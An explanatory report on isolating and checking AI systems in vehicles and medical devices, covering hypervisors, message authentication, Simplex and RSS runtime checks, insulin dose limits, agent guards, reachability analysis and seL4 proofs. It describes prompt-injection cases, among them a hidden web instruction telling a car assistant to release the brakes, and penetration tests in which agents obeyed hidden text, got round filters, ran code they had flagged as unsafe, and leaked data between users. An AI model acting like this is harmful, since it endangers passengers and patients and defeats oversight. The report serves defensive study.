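Entertainment and driver-assistance software may run on the same central computer, where a gateway cannot filter the traffic between them as it would on a cable between two computers. *Automotive HSMs* (2026) warns that such computers need strong isolation, because they combine safety-critical functions with others that used to have their own hardware. Carmakers can provide some of this isolation with a hypervisor, a program that divides a computer into virtual machines, each with its own operating system and its own part of the memory. If the entertainment software crashes or an attacker takes it over, it should not be able to change the braking software's memory.

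ISO 26262, the main safety standard for vehicle electronics, calls the required property "freedom from interference", which means that a failure in a less critical function must not cause a more critical one to fail. The failure could spread by overwriting memory, by taking processor time that the critical function needs, or through wrong, late or missing messages. If a carmaker can't rule this out, it has to develop the less critical software to the same standard as the critical software. That would be very hard for a voice assistant built on a language model, so the carmaker needs the separation to work.

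Timing is harder to separate than memory. *SP-IMPact* (2025) points out that virtual machines with separate areas of memory still share the chip's cache, its main memory and the connections between them. For example, a braking program might have to finish a calculation every 10 milliseconds. If the assistant starts reading a large model from memory during one of these calculations, the braking program's memory requests may have to wait, and its result may come too late even though nothing in its memory has changed.

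Engineers can reduce interference between virtual machines by reserving part of the cache for each one and limiting how often each can use the main memory in a given period. Oliveira (2025), in *H-MBR*, built the memory limit into a hypervisor, so that it applies to a whole virtual machine whatever operating system is inside. The assistant may then respond more slowly, but that delay is acceptable if it lets brake commands arrive on time.

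Freedom from interference concerns failures, not deliberate attacks. A carmaker may have good evidence that a crash in the entertainment system can't delay the brakes, while its hypervisor still has a flaw that an attacker could use to escape from a virtual machine.

### Authenticating messages

A control unit can check a message's origin if the sender adds an authentication code, which is a number calculated from the message, a counter and a secret key. The receiver has the same key and repeats the calculation to check the code. An attacker without the key can produce a valid code only by guessing correctly, and the counter lets the receiver reject a copy of an old message.

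These codes are hard to fit into CAN messages, which hold at most 64 bits of data. Serag and colleagues report that AUTOSAR, an industry partnership that sets standards for vehicle software, suggests a 24-bit code. A random guess would succeed about once in 17 million attempts, but the code leaves only 40 bits for the data. The sender has to split anything longer across several messages, which adds traffic to the bus. Newer buses largely avoid this problem by allowing longer messages.

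Serag and colleagues consider shared keys a more fundamental problem. Every unit on the bus receives the message, so giving a whole group of units the same key is efficient. But any unit in the group can then create valid codes in another's name, so an attacker who takes over one can impersonate them all. If each pair of units has its own key instead, the sender may have to transmit the same message several times. The researchers used formal verification, a kind of mathematical proof, to check the security extensions for CAN XL and for shared-cable Ethernet. Both protected against outsiders but not against a hijacked unit that already had the key.

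Carmakers can reduce the danger by never giving the entertainment unit a key that the brake unit accepts. This doesn't help if an attacker has taken over the brake unit, because that unit can send false brake readings with a valid code.

### Signed updates

Attackers often get control of a unit by replacing its software, as in the Jeep research. Signed updates are meant to prevent this. The carmaker signs each update with a private key, and the unit installs it only if the signature matches the carmaker's public key. In a zonal car, the update travels from the carmaker's server to a central computer, then to a zone controller and then to the unit. *zk-ScalHard* describes Uptane as the industry's standard framework for protecting these updates.

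Some units also use secure boot, which checks the software's signature every time the unit starts. Kurachi and colleagues consider this insufficient, because an attacker may install malicious software after start-up and some units run constantly. People also install their own apps on entertainment systems. A signature confirms only where an update came from, so an update signed by the carmaker can still contain a serious flaw.

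Fixes may also be slow to reach safety-critical controllers. In Business Motoring's *Software-defined vehicles risk cyberattack, safety systems cannot be fixed remotely*, the eSync Alliance claims that many brake, steering and driver assistance controllers receive updates only when the car is serviced, or not at all. It says that most carmakers designed their remote update systems around the entertainment screen and the unit with the cellular link. The alliance promotes a shared system for remote updates, so it has an interest in this claim, and it gives no figures for how many cars are affected.

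Fixes can take a long time to reach even entertainment systems. The supplier of the software with the PerfektBlue flaws released a fix in September 2024, but it had to pass through the maker of the entertainment unit and then the carmaker before reaching vehicles. Business Motoring reports that some vehicles may still have lacked it almost a year later. Remote updates would probably speed up repairs to brake controllers, but they would also give attackers another possible route to those controllers.

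### CAN Disabler

Kurachi and colleagues assume that an attacker has already replaced a unit's software, and try to limit what the unit can send. CAN Disabler is a modified CAN controller, the circuit that puts a unit's messages on the bus. Whenever the unit's software asks to send a message, the circuit checks:

- whether the message is in a permitted mailbox, one of the slots that hold outgoing messages
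- whether its identifier is on the unit's allowlist
- whether enough time has passed since the unit last sent that message.

If any check fails, the circuit discards the message. The carmaker writes the allowlist before delivery, or the unit loads it during a secure start-up and then locks it. Some insurers have customers plug in a small device that records mileage. This device only needs to read messages, so the carmaker or supplier could disable all of its outgoing mailboxes, and attackers who took it over could not send anything through the controller.

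The researchers tested the design on a single development board, not in a car. With all outgoing mailboxes disabled, the board sent nothing. When a program tried to send messages with arbitrary identifiers, only those on the allowlist reached the bus. The circuit also spaced out messages from a program that tried to flood the bus. The checks took at most 6.25 microseconds, about the time it takes to send three or four bits at a common CAN speed. Adding them also seems to more than double the size of the controller circuit, which would matter to carmakers trying to keep chip costs down.

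The paper appeared in August 2026, but *A Proposal of the Device Disabler for Controller Area Network* (Ueda, Kurachi and colleagues, 2019) had already reported the same measurements. The flooding program tried to send a message every 10 microseconds according to the 2019 version, and every 10 milliseconds according to the 2026 version. The earlier figure is probably right, since one message every 10 milliseconds would hardly flood the network.

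CAN Disabler can't prevent an attacker from replacing a unit's software, and the hijacked unit can still put false data in the messages it is permitted to send. Kurachi and colleagues say that in the Jeep, the circuit would have blocked messages belonging to other units but not those the hijacked unit was supposed to send. The circuit checks only the unit that contains it, so it can't block forged messages from elsewhere. A unit with a long allowlist might still send enough permitted messages to crowd the bus.

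Some attackers may be able to bypass CAN Disabler. Serag and colleagues describe attacks in which software on common chips disconnects the CAN controller and drives the wires through a different circuit. CAN Disabler is part of the controller, so these messages would presumably bypass it unless the chip's designers also blocked that route.

### From the voice assistant to the brakes

Suppose a passenger asks the voice assistant to set the cabin to 21 degrees. Later, the assistant reads a web page containing a hidden instruction to release the brakes. The car should carry out the passenger's request but block the hidden instruction even if one or two barriers fail.

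Such requests could take a route like the one used in a research vehicle. In *LLM-Empowered Event-Chain Driven Code Generation for ADAS in SDV systems* (Petrovic, Kroth and colleagues, 2025), a language model wrote software that turned on the hazard lights of a modified Volkswagen ID. Buzz when a camera detected a person. The software used named signals from a catalogue, which a gateway translated into CAN messages. The vehicle had separate gateways for body functions, such as the lights, and for moving the car. The model wrote the program in advance and did not take requests from passengers.

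With the barriers from this section added, a voice assistant's two requests might go like this:

| Stage | Set the cabin to 21 degrees | Release the brakes |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | Requests the temperature function | Should refuse, but may not |
| Vehicle interface | Accepts: the function is on the assistant's list and 21 is within range | Refuses: the list has no brake function |
| Gateway | Passes the message to the climate control | Refuses: no rule allows a brake command from the entertainment side |
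| Control unit | Climate unit checks the message and sets the temperature | Brake unit refuses: the message has no valid code from a permitted sender |

The language model's refusal is the least reliable safeguard, because a hidden instruction may override it. The vehicle interface is an ordinary program that checks each request against a list of permitted ones. If it offers no brake function, the model can't use it to operate the brakes, however the request is phrased. *LLM-Empowered Functional Safety and Security by Design in Automotive Systems* (Petrovic, Zolfaghari and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar check for software under development, which rejects signals that are missing from the catalogue or have values outside the permitted range.

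An attacker who has taken over the whole entertainment unit, as with PerfektBlue, can bypass the interface and write messages directly. The gateway then has to block the brake command. If the attacker has taken over the gateway too, the brake unit can still reject the command unless the gateway holds a key that the brake unit accepts. Separate gateways for body functions and driving functions also help, but only if the assistant has no route to the driving gateway.

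None of these barriers blocks a harmful request that the assistant is allowed to make. On a hot day, a hijacked assistant could still turn the heating up as far as the interface permits, so the carmaker also has to set a safe temperature range.

### When the software has to steer

An automated driving system needs access through these barriers to control the car. The vehicle interface has to offer steering and braking, the gateway has to pass the system's commands, and the control units have to accept its authentication codes. The carmaker can still separate the driving system from the entertainment system and most of the internet, which makes an attack harder. But if the driving system mistakes a shadow for an obstacle and brakes hard on a motorway, the barriers won't block the command, because it comes from a permitted sender with a valid code.

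Serag and colleagues reach a similar limit by imagining an ideal bus, on which no unit can read messages meant for others, forge a message or block the traffic. An attacker who took over a unit could still make it send false data. To detect this, another part of the car would have to compare the data with the driver's actions, the other sensors and how the car can physically move. The researchers think engineers could do this for a simple system such as a lift, but that a car is much harder to model. A mistaken command from an automated driving system poses the same problem even without an attacker, so a useful check has to consider what the command would make the car do.

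## How can a simpler program check an AI system's actions before they take effect?

A simpler program can predict where an AI system's next action could lead, and take over before the system reaches a situation it can't safely get out of. This works best for things engineers can measure and predict, such as speed and distance. It is harder in medicine, where the simpler program may have no harmless action to fall back on, and harder still when an AI agent's mistakes don't show up in any measurement.

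### The Simplex design

The best-known design of this kind is Lui Sha's Simplex. Crenshaw (2008), whose dissertation Sha supervised, traces it to Sha's 2001 paper "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity" and describes it as a way to combine two algorithms so that a system has the safety of one and the features of the other.

*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the idea with a sorting program. Suppose a programmer has a slow program that is proven correct and a fast one that nobody can verify. The fast program runs first, and may rearrange the items in a list but not change, add or remove any. A small checker then checks whether the result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list instead, so the user always gets a correctly sorted list, however many errors the fast program contains.

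A steering command is harder to check, because there may be no way to tell whether it is correct. Simplex only checks whether the command would leave the system in a state that a simple controller can handle. It has three parts:

- The complex controller is capable but unverified, and is normally in charge. It could be a neural network.
- The simple controller performs less well, but engineers can verify that it is safe.
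- The switch checks what the complex controller is about to do and gives control to the simple one when necessary.

Sha gives the Boeing 777 as a real-world example. Its normal flight control software is complex, while its secondary controller uses control laws from the older 747, which had been in service for over 25 years. Under the normal software, the aircraft should fly only in conditions that the secondary controller could also handle.

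### When the switch takes over

A state is recoverable if the simple controller can keep the system safe from that point on. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) also requires the simple controller to keep the system within the recoverable states. The complex controller stays in control only while every state the system could reach before the next check is recoverable.

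For example, suppose an automated shuttle is heading for a wall at 10 m/s, and its simple controller can only brake, at 4 m/s². It needs 12.5 metres to stop. But the switch checks only every 0.1 seconds, and the complex controller could accelerate between checks. At 3 m/s², the shuttle would cover about 1 metre in that time and reach 10.3 m/s, then need another 13.3 metres to stop. The switch therefore has to take over when the wall is about 14.3 metres away. If it checked only every half second, it would have to take over at about 21.9 metres.

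Most systems have more variables than this, so engineers approximate the set of recoverable states. They often shrink the set by a safety margin based on how fast the state can change and the time between checks. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) instead predicts the vehicle's state one step ahead. It also keeps the simple controller in control for a minimum time, so that the vehicle settles before the complex controller takes over again.

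The switch takes over needlessly if engineers underestimate the set of recoverable states, and may act too late if they overestimate it. According to *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026), how well engineers can describe this set still limits switching rules.

Engineers normally have to prove in advance that the simple controller is safe. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces that proof with checks while the system is running. In designs like this, the switch checks a sequence of planned commands and uses a stored safe sequence if it can't approve a new one in time. For a car, the stored sequence might be a path to the roadside. In one of the paper's case studies, neural networks steered groups of simulated F-16 aircraft without collisions,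 even though the networks sometimes gave unsafe commands.

*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that Simplex guarantees safety only if the simple controller and the switch both run in every control cycle, so an operating system crash can remove the protection. A carmaker that puts them on the same chip as the complex controller therefore needs the separation of memory and timing that a hypervisor is meant to provide. Sha's group planned to build the simple part into a programmable chip, where operating system faults couldn't affect it.

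### A safe following distance

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a set of driving rules that a separate program can check, whatever software is driving the car. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua developed it at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and automated driving technology, and described it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). They argue that testing alone can't show that a car is safe enough. Confirming their target of one death per billion hours of driving would take about 30 billion miles of test driving, and a change to the planning software would mean starting again.

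The simplest rule is not to hit the car in front. In the worst case, the front car brakes hard, and the rear car takes a moment to respond and may even be accelerating during that moment. The safe distance is:

d = max(0, v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)²/(2·b_min) − v_f²/(2·b_max))

- d is the smallest safe gap between the cars.
- v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars.
- ρ (rho) is the rear car's response time.
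- a is the most the rear car could accelerate during that time.
- b_min is the least braking that the rear car will apply afterwards.
- b_max is the hardest braking that the rear car expects from the front car.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h), with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 3 m/s², b_min = 4 m/s² and b_max = 8 m/s². During the response time, the rear car covers 15.4 metres and reaches 31.5 m/s. It then needs 124.0 metres to stop. The front car stops in 56.3 metres, so the safe distance is 15.4 + 124.0 − 56.3, or about 83 metres.

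The result depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Change to the example | Safe distance |
|---|---|
| No change | 83 m |
| The front car may brake at 10 m/s² | 94 m |
| The front car may stop instantly | 139 m |
| The rear car brakes at 6 m/s² | 42 m |
| The rear car brakes at 8 m/s² | 21 m |
| The rear car takes 1 second to respond | 111 m |

A carmaker can shorten the following distance a lot by promising harder braking, but the car then has to achieve it with worn tyres on a wet road. The carmaker also can't know how hard the car in front will brake. If the rear car keeps 83 metres and the front car brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8, the rear car could hit it at about 34 km/h. That assumes the rear car brakes only at its minimum rate, and in practice it would probably brake harder. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set these values because they determine which risks a driver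 is allowed to take.

Response time will matter more if carmakers move some of the computing out of the car, because a slow connection could delay the car's response. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) adapts the rules to such systems.

When the gap becomes too small, the rear car has the response time ρ to react. It must then brake at a rate of at least b_min until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. With several cars nearby, the program calculates a limit for each and applies the strictest. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car following this rule never hits the one in front, provided that the front car doesn't reverse or brake harder than b_max. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formally verifies the rules for cars travelling in the same direction and towards each other.

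The rule works much like Simplex, with braking as the simple controller. The shuttle example uses the same formula, with a stationary object in front and a response time of 0.1 seconds. But RSS is only meant to stop a car from causing accidents. A car surrounded by others on a motorway could still be hit, whatever it does.

### Limits on insulin doses

Automated insulin dosing has similar checks. A controller calculates the dose, and simpler rules limit what the pump may deliver. *Assessing the efficacy, safety and utility of 6-month day-and-night automated closed-loop insulin*, the plan for a trial in children and adolescents, sets these rules:

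- The pump may not exceed a maximum rate.
- It suspends insulin if the sensor shows glucose at or below 77 mg/dL (4.3 mmol/L), or falling rapidly.
- If the sensor fails or the phone running the software is out of range, the pump returns to a preset rate within 30 minutes.

Commercial systems work in much the same way. FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* for the Omnipod 5 says the controller calculates insulin delivery every 5 minutes. After 20 minutes without sensor data, the controller gives no more than the preset background dose. The FDA has a separate category for software that only suspends and resumes insulin, according to its *Product Classification*. It cleared a Medtronic version in February 2026, according to its *510(k) Clearance Letter* (2026).

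In the main Omnipod 5 trial, 240 people used the system for three months. The average share of time that glucose was between 70 and 180 mg/dL rose from 52.5% to 68.0% in children and from 64.7% to 73.9% in adolescents and adults. Three people had severe low glucose, which the investigators did not attribute to the device. The results are encouraging, but the trial had no separate control group. It also tested the controller and its limits together, so it doesn't show how much harm the limits prevented.

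### Why a pump can't simply stop

Braking slows a car within seconds, but an insulin pump can only stop delivering more insulin, not remove what it has already delivered. *The use of technology in diabetes in pregnancy*, a statement by Italian diabetes associations, warns that suspending insulin works too slowly to treat low glucose. In pregnancy, most low readings come 1.5 to 4 hours after a mealtime dose, when that insulin is already in the body. The patient has to eat fast-acting carbohydrate, and if the pump also stays suspended, glucose may rebound too high.

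Stopping insulin for too long is also dangerous, so the fallback needs a time limit. *Algorithms for a Single Hormone Closed-Loop Artificial Pancreas* identifies low glucose as the greatest short-term risk and high glucose from too little insulin as a longer-term one. FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* describes Basal-IQ, software that suspends insulin when glucose is below 70 mg/dL or likely to fall below 80 mg/dL within 30 minutes. It normally resumes insulin when glucose starts to rise, but it also does so after 120 minutes of suspension in any 150-minute period.

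When the sensor fails, the controller can't determine whether the patient's glucose is closer to being dangerously high or dangerously low. Returning to the preset insulin rate is a reasonable compromise because it suits the patient on an ordinary day, but it may be too much after hard exercise. Some research systems can also deliver glucagon, a hormone that raises glucose. This can help the controller counter low glucose, but the pump then has to deliver two drugs safely.

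With some drugs, refusing a dose is a good fallback. Sha gives the example of a pump that lets patients press a button for more morphine after surgery. Patients can't be expected to choose safely every time, and too much morphine can kill them. The pump can therefore refuse another dose until enough time has passed. This may leave the patient in pain, but that is usually safer than an overdose.

### CyberLLM

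A program can compare speed, distance or glucose with a limit, but an AI agent that repairs a car's software needs a different kind of check. *CyberLLM* (Petrovic, Jeddou and colleagues, August 2026) describes a set of agents that look for security flaws in vehicle software and propose repairs. A separate guard must approve each step before it runs.

The agents scan the source code, the logs and the connections between units. Fixed rules find the more obvious flaws, and a language model looks for others. A decision agent chooses how strong the response should be, and another program turns the decision into steps, mostly from a fixed playbook. The guard then checks four properties of each step:

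- Task alignment: the agent's objective is on a permitted list.
- Action alignment: this kind of action suits the objective. An agent asked only to inspect something shouldn't change it.
- Source authorization: every input that led to the action came from an authenticated source.
- Data isolation: the action writes only to trusted destinations.

Ordinary code checks all four. A separate language model also judges whether the action serves the objective. This model can block an action the code allows, but it can't override the code when it blocks one. This is sensible because an attacker who fools the model still has to get past the code.

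Petrovic and colleagues also claim that the judging model stays "untainted" if an attacker hijacks the scanners. This may be too optimistic, because the model reads a description of the action and its context, which could contain the attacker's text. When the guard refuses a plan, the system plans a stronger response. The guard has to approve that too, but it could disrupt more of the car's functions.

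The researchers planted 47 flaws in nine pieces of vehicle software. The fixed rules found 16 of them. Adding GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, raised the total to 33. Neither version raised a false alarm on two pieces of software without planted flaws. The detection rate is probably somewhat inflated, because the researchers wrote the software themselves and describe improving the scanner in stages as its score rose. A newer model might find more flaws.

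These results cover only the scanners. The paper gives no figures for how many harmful actions the guard blocked or how many useful ones it refused. Its conclusion that the system never takes an unsafe action without approval is therefore based only on the design.

None of the four properties directly concerns the car's movement either. Suppose an agent tries to restart the brake controller to install a genuine repair. The objective, source and destination could all be acceptable, but restarting the controller at motorway speed would be dangerous. A carmaker could add a rule that the car must be parked, which would bring the guard closer to a Simplex check.

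### When the checker gets the same false data

In the usual Simplex design, both controllers receive the same sensor data, as *A Container-based DoS Attack-Resilient Control Framework for Real-Time UAV Systems* (2018) describes. If the data are wrong, the simple controller may make the same mistake as the complex one, and the switch may not trigger.

*Systematically Assessing the Security Risks of AI/ML-enabled Connected Healthcare Systems* (Elnawawy, Hallajiyan and colleagues, 2024) examines this danger in insulin dosing, where an attacker could change glucose readings sent over Bluetooth from the sensor to an app. If the readings are falsely high, the app may recommend insulin that the patient doesn't need.

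The researchers used records from six people with type 1 diabetes. The commercial app's algorithm is secret, so they tested a published model that forecasts glucose. The table gives the lowest and highest share of cases, depending on the patient, in which the attack made the model forecast high glucose:

| True glucose level | Fasting | After a meal |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 67% to 100% | 44% to 98% |
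| Low | 72% to 100% | 28% to 100% |

The researchers altered stored data and relied on earlier research for the Bluetooth attack. They did not intercept a real sensor's signal or run a pump, so these percentages are not rates of overdose. A maximum dose would help, because it applies whatever the sensor reports. It would have to limit the total over several hours as well as each dose, or the attacker could cause harm with many small doses. A rule that suspends insulin at low glucose would probably not help, because it would depend on the same false readings.

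Elnawawy and colleagues also examined 20 of the 521 AI-enabled devices that the FDA had authorised at the time. They found known security flaws in equipment compatible with nine of the 20. Manufacturers may have fixed some of these flaws since then, but the FDA's list of AI-enabled devices has nearly tripled.

Sensor readings can be wrong even without an attack. The FDA warns people who take the drug hydroxyurea not to use the Omnipod 5 controller, because the drug makes the glucose sensor read too high, which can lead to a dangerous insulin overdose.

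More recent work on vehicles describes the same weakness. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) models a car that makes perfect driving decisions but can still crash if it fails to detect a hazard. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) analyses a recorded scene in which the perception software missed a car ahead in the same lane for 38 frames. An RSS check that relied on this software could not have calculated the distance to that car. A gentle lane change could have avoided the car, but the driving system would first have had to detect it.

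The main remedy is to give the checker a separate source of information. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues recommend at least two independent systems for detecting each object. If each system fails dangerously in one hour out of 30,000, and the failures are independent, both will fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. But heavy rain could affect both systems at once, which would make joint failures much more frequent.

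For insulin dosing, a finger-prick test is a useful second measurement of glucose. *Assessing the effectiveness of a 3-month day-and-night home closed-loop control* has patients test before breakfast and evening meals, and recalibrate the sensor if it reads more than 3.0 mmol/L (54 mg/dL) too high. This leaves many hours between tests. FDA's *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (2022) requires secure connections and safe operation when data fall outside the specified limits. These requirements make an attack harder, but they don't detect a plausible but wrong reading from a genuine sensor.

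### When no fallback is safe

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes an aircraft system that prevents crashes into the ground. Its fallback is a fixed manoeuvre in which the aircraft rolls and pulls up. A fixed manoeuvre works here because an aircraft about to hit the ground almost always needs to climb. A car about to hit something usually needs to brake, but braking can be the wrong choice if a lorry is close behind.

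Designers can keep the complex controller away from states that have no safe fallback, as with the Boeing 777. An automated driving system could avoid roads where it can't pull over, though this would make it less useful. A hospital can't avoid such states when a patient already depends on a drug, and calling a nurse helps only if someone arrives in time.

### When the check is too cautious

A check can be so strict that it prevents nearly every accident of one kind but makes the system useless. If an RSS check assumed that every car in front might stop instantly, the car in the example would need a gap of 139 metres. Other drivers would keep moving into the gap, and the car would have to brake each time. Similarly, an insulin pump that suspends delivery too readily would often leave the patient's glucose too high.

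False detections make this worse. In the scene from *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics*, the software detected a non-existent object for 24 frames. The braking required was moderate in each frame, about 1.5 m/s², but the lost speed added up to a score of 17.5 m/s. The analysis also flagged two false objects that were not in the car's way, one on the opposite side of the road and the other about 32 metres to the side. A measure of the steering needed to avoid each object was correctly zero for both.

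Engineers can make a check less cautious by giving it better information, such as a map of the lanes or a more accurate set of recoverable states. They can also relax its assumptions, but that adds risk. To choose sensibly, they need to count needless interventions as well as accidents in their tests.

### Harms that the check doesn't measure

One person in the Omnipod 5 trial developed ketoacidosis, a dangerous condition caused by too little insulin, after a suspected failure at the site where insulin enters the body. A program that only limits commanded doses can't detect when insulin fails to reach the patient. Engineers could add another measurement, such as blood ketones, which rise when the body lacks insulin.

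A simple program can miss harms that have no obvious measurement. A hospital's AI agent might order a normal dose of a common drug for the wrong patient, or write a summary that leaves out a fact the surgeon needs. A program can compare an order with the patient's weight and allergies, but not with everything a good doctor would consider. A car can likewise keep a safe distance from every other vehicle while blocking an ambulance. The vehicle standard ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise even though nothing has broken. Engineers can add a rule for each harm they foresee, but the check will still miss the rest.

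## How can anyone show that an access limit or a sandbox holds?

A hospital or carmaker can check an access limit by inspecting the settings that are supposed to enforce it, or by paying testers to attack the system. For a small piece of software, researchers can also prove mathematically that the code never breaks a stated rule.

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
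| Inspection of the configuration | Which connections the written rules allow | The records are complete, and the equipment follows them |
| Attack test | That an attack works, or that these testers didn't find one that does | The tested copy matches the system in use, and real attackers are no better than the testers |
| Mathematical proof | That the code can never break a stated rule | The hardware and the unproven code work correctly, and the rule is the right one |

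### Finding indirect routes

Suppose a hospital network has five parts: an AI agent, a records interface, a pump server, a group of infusion pumps and a time server. The rules allow four connections:

- The agent may call the records interface to read records and create orders.
- The records interface may write prescriptions to the pump server.
- The pump server may send settings to the pumps.
- The time server may send the time to the pumps.

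The hospital doesn't want the agent to be able to change a pump's settings. But the agent can create an order, the records interface can pass it to the pump server, and the pump server can send it to a pump. Someone who reviews the four rules one at a time will probably still approve them all, because each has a good reason and none mentions both the agent and the pumps.

A program can find this route by starting at each part and following the permitted links until it reaches nothing new:

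| Starting point | After one link | After two links | After three links |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI agent | Records interface | Pump server | Pumps |
| Records interface | Pump server | Pumps | – |
| Pump server | Pumps | – | – |
| Time server | Pumps | – | – |
| Pumps | – | – | – |

The rules directly connect four of the seven pairs in the table. The other three pairs, which are connected indirectly, are the agent and the pump server, the agent and the pumps, and the records interface and the pumps. Mathematicians call the full set the transitive closure. *Applying Formal Methods to Networking* (2013) describes it as an efficient way to answer "where can we get from here?"

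Anyone could trace five parts by hand, but real networks are much larger. According to the same survey, Stanford University's network had 1,584 rules in 71 access lists. Many of the rules overlapped, so a tool by Yang and Lam could reduce them to 21 distinct conditions, which makes the chains much faster to compute.

A route on this map doesn't prove that harm can travel along it. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) uses reachability between agents only as a cautious first screen, because each link in a chain may carry different information. For example, if the records interface passes on only prescriptions that a pharmacist has signed, it blocks the agent's unsigned orders. The hospital then has to check that the agent can't sign for the pharmacist.

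A map of single links can also miss actions that need several things at once. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) gives the example of a travel system that can offer a package deal only once it has a flight booking, a hotel booking and an insurance quote. In the hospital, an order and a signature might each be harmless alone but together start a drug. The program therefore has to track combinations as well as single links.

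Once the hospital has found an unwanted route, it can remove a link or restrict what passes along it. *FAVA* (2026) proposes a checker that compares a map of permissions with a list of forbidden flows and returns any path that allows one, so an administrator can see where to intervene. *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (2026) would limit each chain of calls to the permissions that all its programs share. If the agent may only read records and draft orders, the records interface could not program a pump on the agent's behalf, even though it can do so for a pharmacist.

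All of this relies on accurate configuration records. Neither a review of the settings nor a fleet audit like Maiti's would have revealed the hidden network function in the Contec patient monitor. Someone has to test the equipment to find out what it actually does.

### Penetration tests on two agent systems

A penetration test is an authorised attack made to find weaknesses. Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues at IBM Research carried out two in 2025 and described them in *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (May 2026). One targeted an assistant that reads bug reports on GitHub, a code-sharing site, and proposes repairs. The other targeted a platform where customers build their own chatbot agents. Both targets were proprietary products that had gone through stricter development and review than most open-source agents.

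The testers managed to run their own commands on the computers that hosted both systems. They found several weaknesses and recommended controls for them:

| Weakness | Recommended control |
|---|---|
| The assistant read malicious text that a human reviewer couldn't see | Check outside text for hidden instructions before the model reads it |
| A filter compared commands with lists of permitted and banned text, but some permitted commands could start other programs | Have the operating system enforce the limits, and judge each request by the user, the data and the task |
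| Programs in both systems could connect to outside computers without restriction | Allow only listed destinations |
| The platform's sandbox contained security certificates, internal addresses and files from earlier sessions | Start from a minimal, clean environment |
| Existing monitoring ignored the attack because it came from a trusted internal service | Log the agent's own steps as well as its network traffic |

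The assistant's developers had assumed that a user who sent a bug report to the agent consented to everything the agent then did. Hidden text undermines that assumption. It could also weaken a doctor's approval of an agent's drafts, because the model may read text in a referral letter's file that the doctor can't see on the screen.

The assistant's sandbox also failed to contain the damage, because the testers could use it to reach stored copies of code from other projects that used the assistant. On the chatbot platform, the model identified a piece of code as potentially unsafe but wrote and ran it anyway.

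The testers had the source code, which made their work faster, though Eykholt and colleagues think a determined attacker could have worked out much the same without it. The results prove that these weaknesses existed in 2025, but two systems are too few to show how common they are, and neither system was medical or automotive. The paper also reports no retest after the developers made repairs.

### Checking whether an attack worked

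Testers can't rely on an agent's own account of what it did. Pirch and colleagues, who compared four popular agents with operating systems, instead monitored the computer for the event each attack was meant to cause, such as a change to a protected file. They restored the computer to the same clean state before every run. They allowed each attack three attempts and counted it as successful if any attempt worked.

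None of the four agents withstood all the attacks that applied to it:

| Agent | Successful attacks | Successful attacks on protected files and settings |
|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | 16 of 16 | 5 of 5 |
| NemoClaw | 11 of 16 | 1 of 5 |
| IronClaw | 7 of 12 | 1 of 5 |
| Nanobot | 7 of 15 | 0 of 5 |

The last column covers the attacks that a sandbox should stop. OpenClaw doesn't use one by default. Nanobot's sandbox is also off by default, but the researchers turned it on, as the documentation recommends, and it blocked all five attacks. IronClaw and NemoClaw each let one attack through because of small mistakes in their protection. A sandbox can work, but a test result for one set of settings may not hold for another.

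Every agent also let one user obtain another user's data and sent messages to people it had no permission to contact. A hospital that shares one agent among several doctors should therefore test whether one doctor can use it to reach another doctor's patients.

### What the seL4 proof covers

An attack test can find a hole in a sandbox, but it can't show that none are left. A mathematical proof can show this if its assumptions hold. The best-known example is the proof for seL4, a small operating-system kernel. Such a proof matters for sandboxing because a flaw in a kernel can defeat every sandbox that depends on it.

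In *seL4*, Heiser (2026) estimates that mainstream operating systems, with tens of millions of lines of code, contain thousands of faults. The seL4 kernel has only about 10,000 to 12,000 lines because it leaves files, networking and device drivers to ordinary programs, which have fewer privileges. It is also small enough to prove correct.

In 2009, Klein (2009) and colleagues published a proof that the kernel's code always follows its specification, a precise description of what the kernel may do. A computer checked each step. According to Heiser, the work took 11 person-years and needed 200,000 lines of proof for about 8,500 lines of code. Researchers later proved three properties that matter for sandboxes:

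- Integrity: a program can't change data unless the access policy allows it.
- Confidentiality: a program can't learn another program's data without permission.
- Authority confinement: no program ever gains more access than the policy predicts.

Authority confinement makes reachability analysis much more reliable. An engineer can draw the permitted links between programs, compute every chain they form, and rely on seL4 to block any others. But the proof doesn't help the engineer choose the right links. If the five parts of the hospital example were programs on one seL4 computer, the kernel would correctly deliver the agent's order along the permitted chain to the pumps.

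seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what could still go wrong. The main assumptions are:

- The hardware works as the manufacturer describes, and nobody has tampered with it.
- About 340 lines of low-level code for Arm processors and 1,200 lines of start-up code are correct.
- Devices that can write directly to memory don't overwrite the kernel.
- Secrets don't leak through the time that operations take. This applies only to the confidentiality proof.

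The proofs also cover only certain processors and settings. seL4's *Verified Configurations* shows that the version for 64-bit Intel-type processors has a proof that the code follows its specification, but no proof of integrity or confidentiality. For 64-bit Arm processors, *seL4 security proofs now complete on AArch64* reports that the confidentiality proof is finished.

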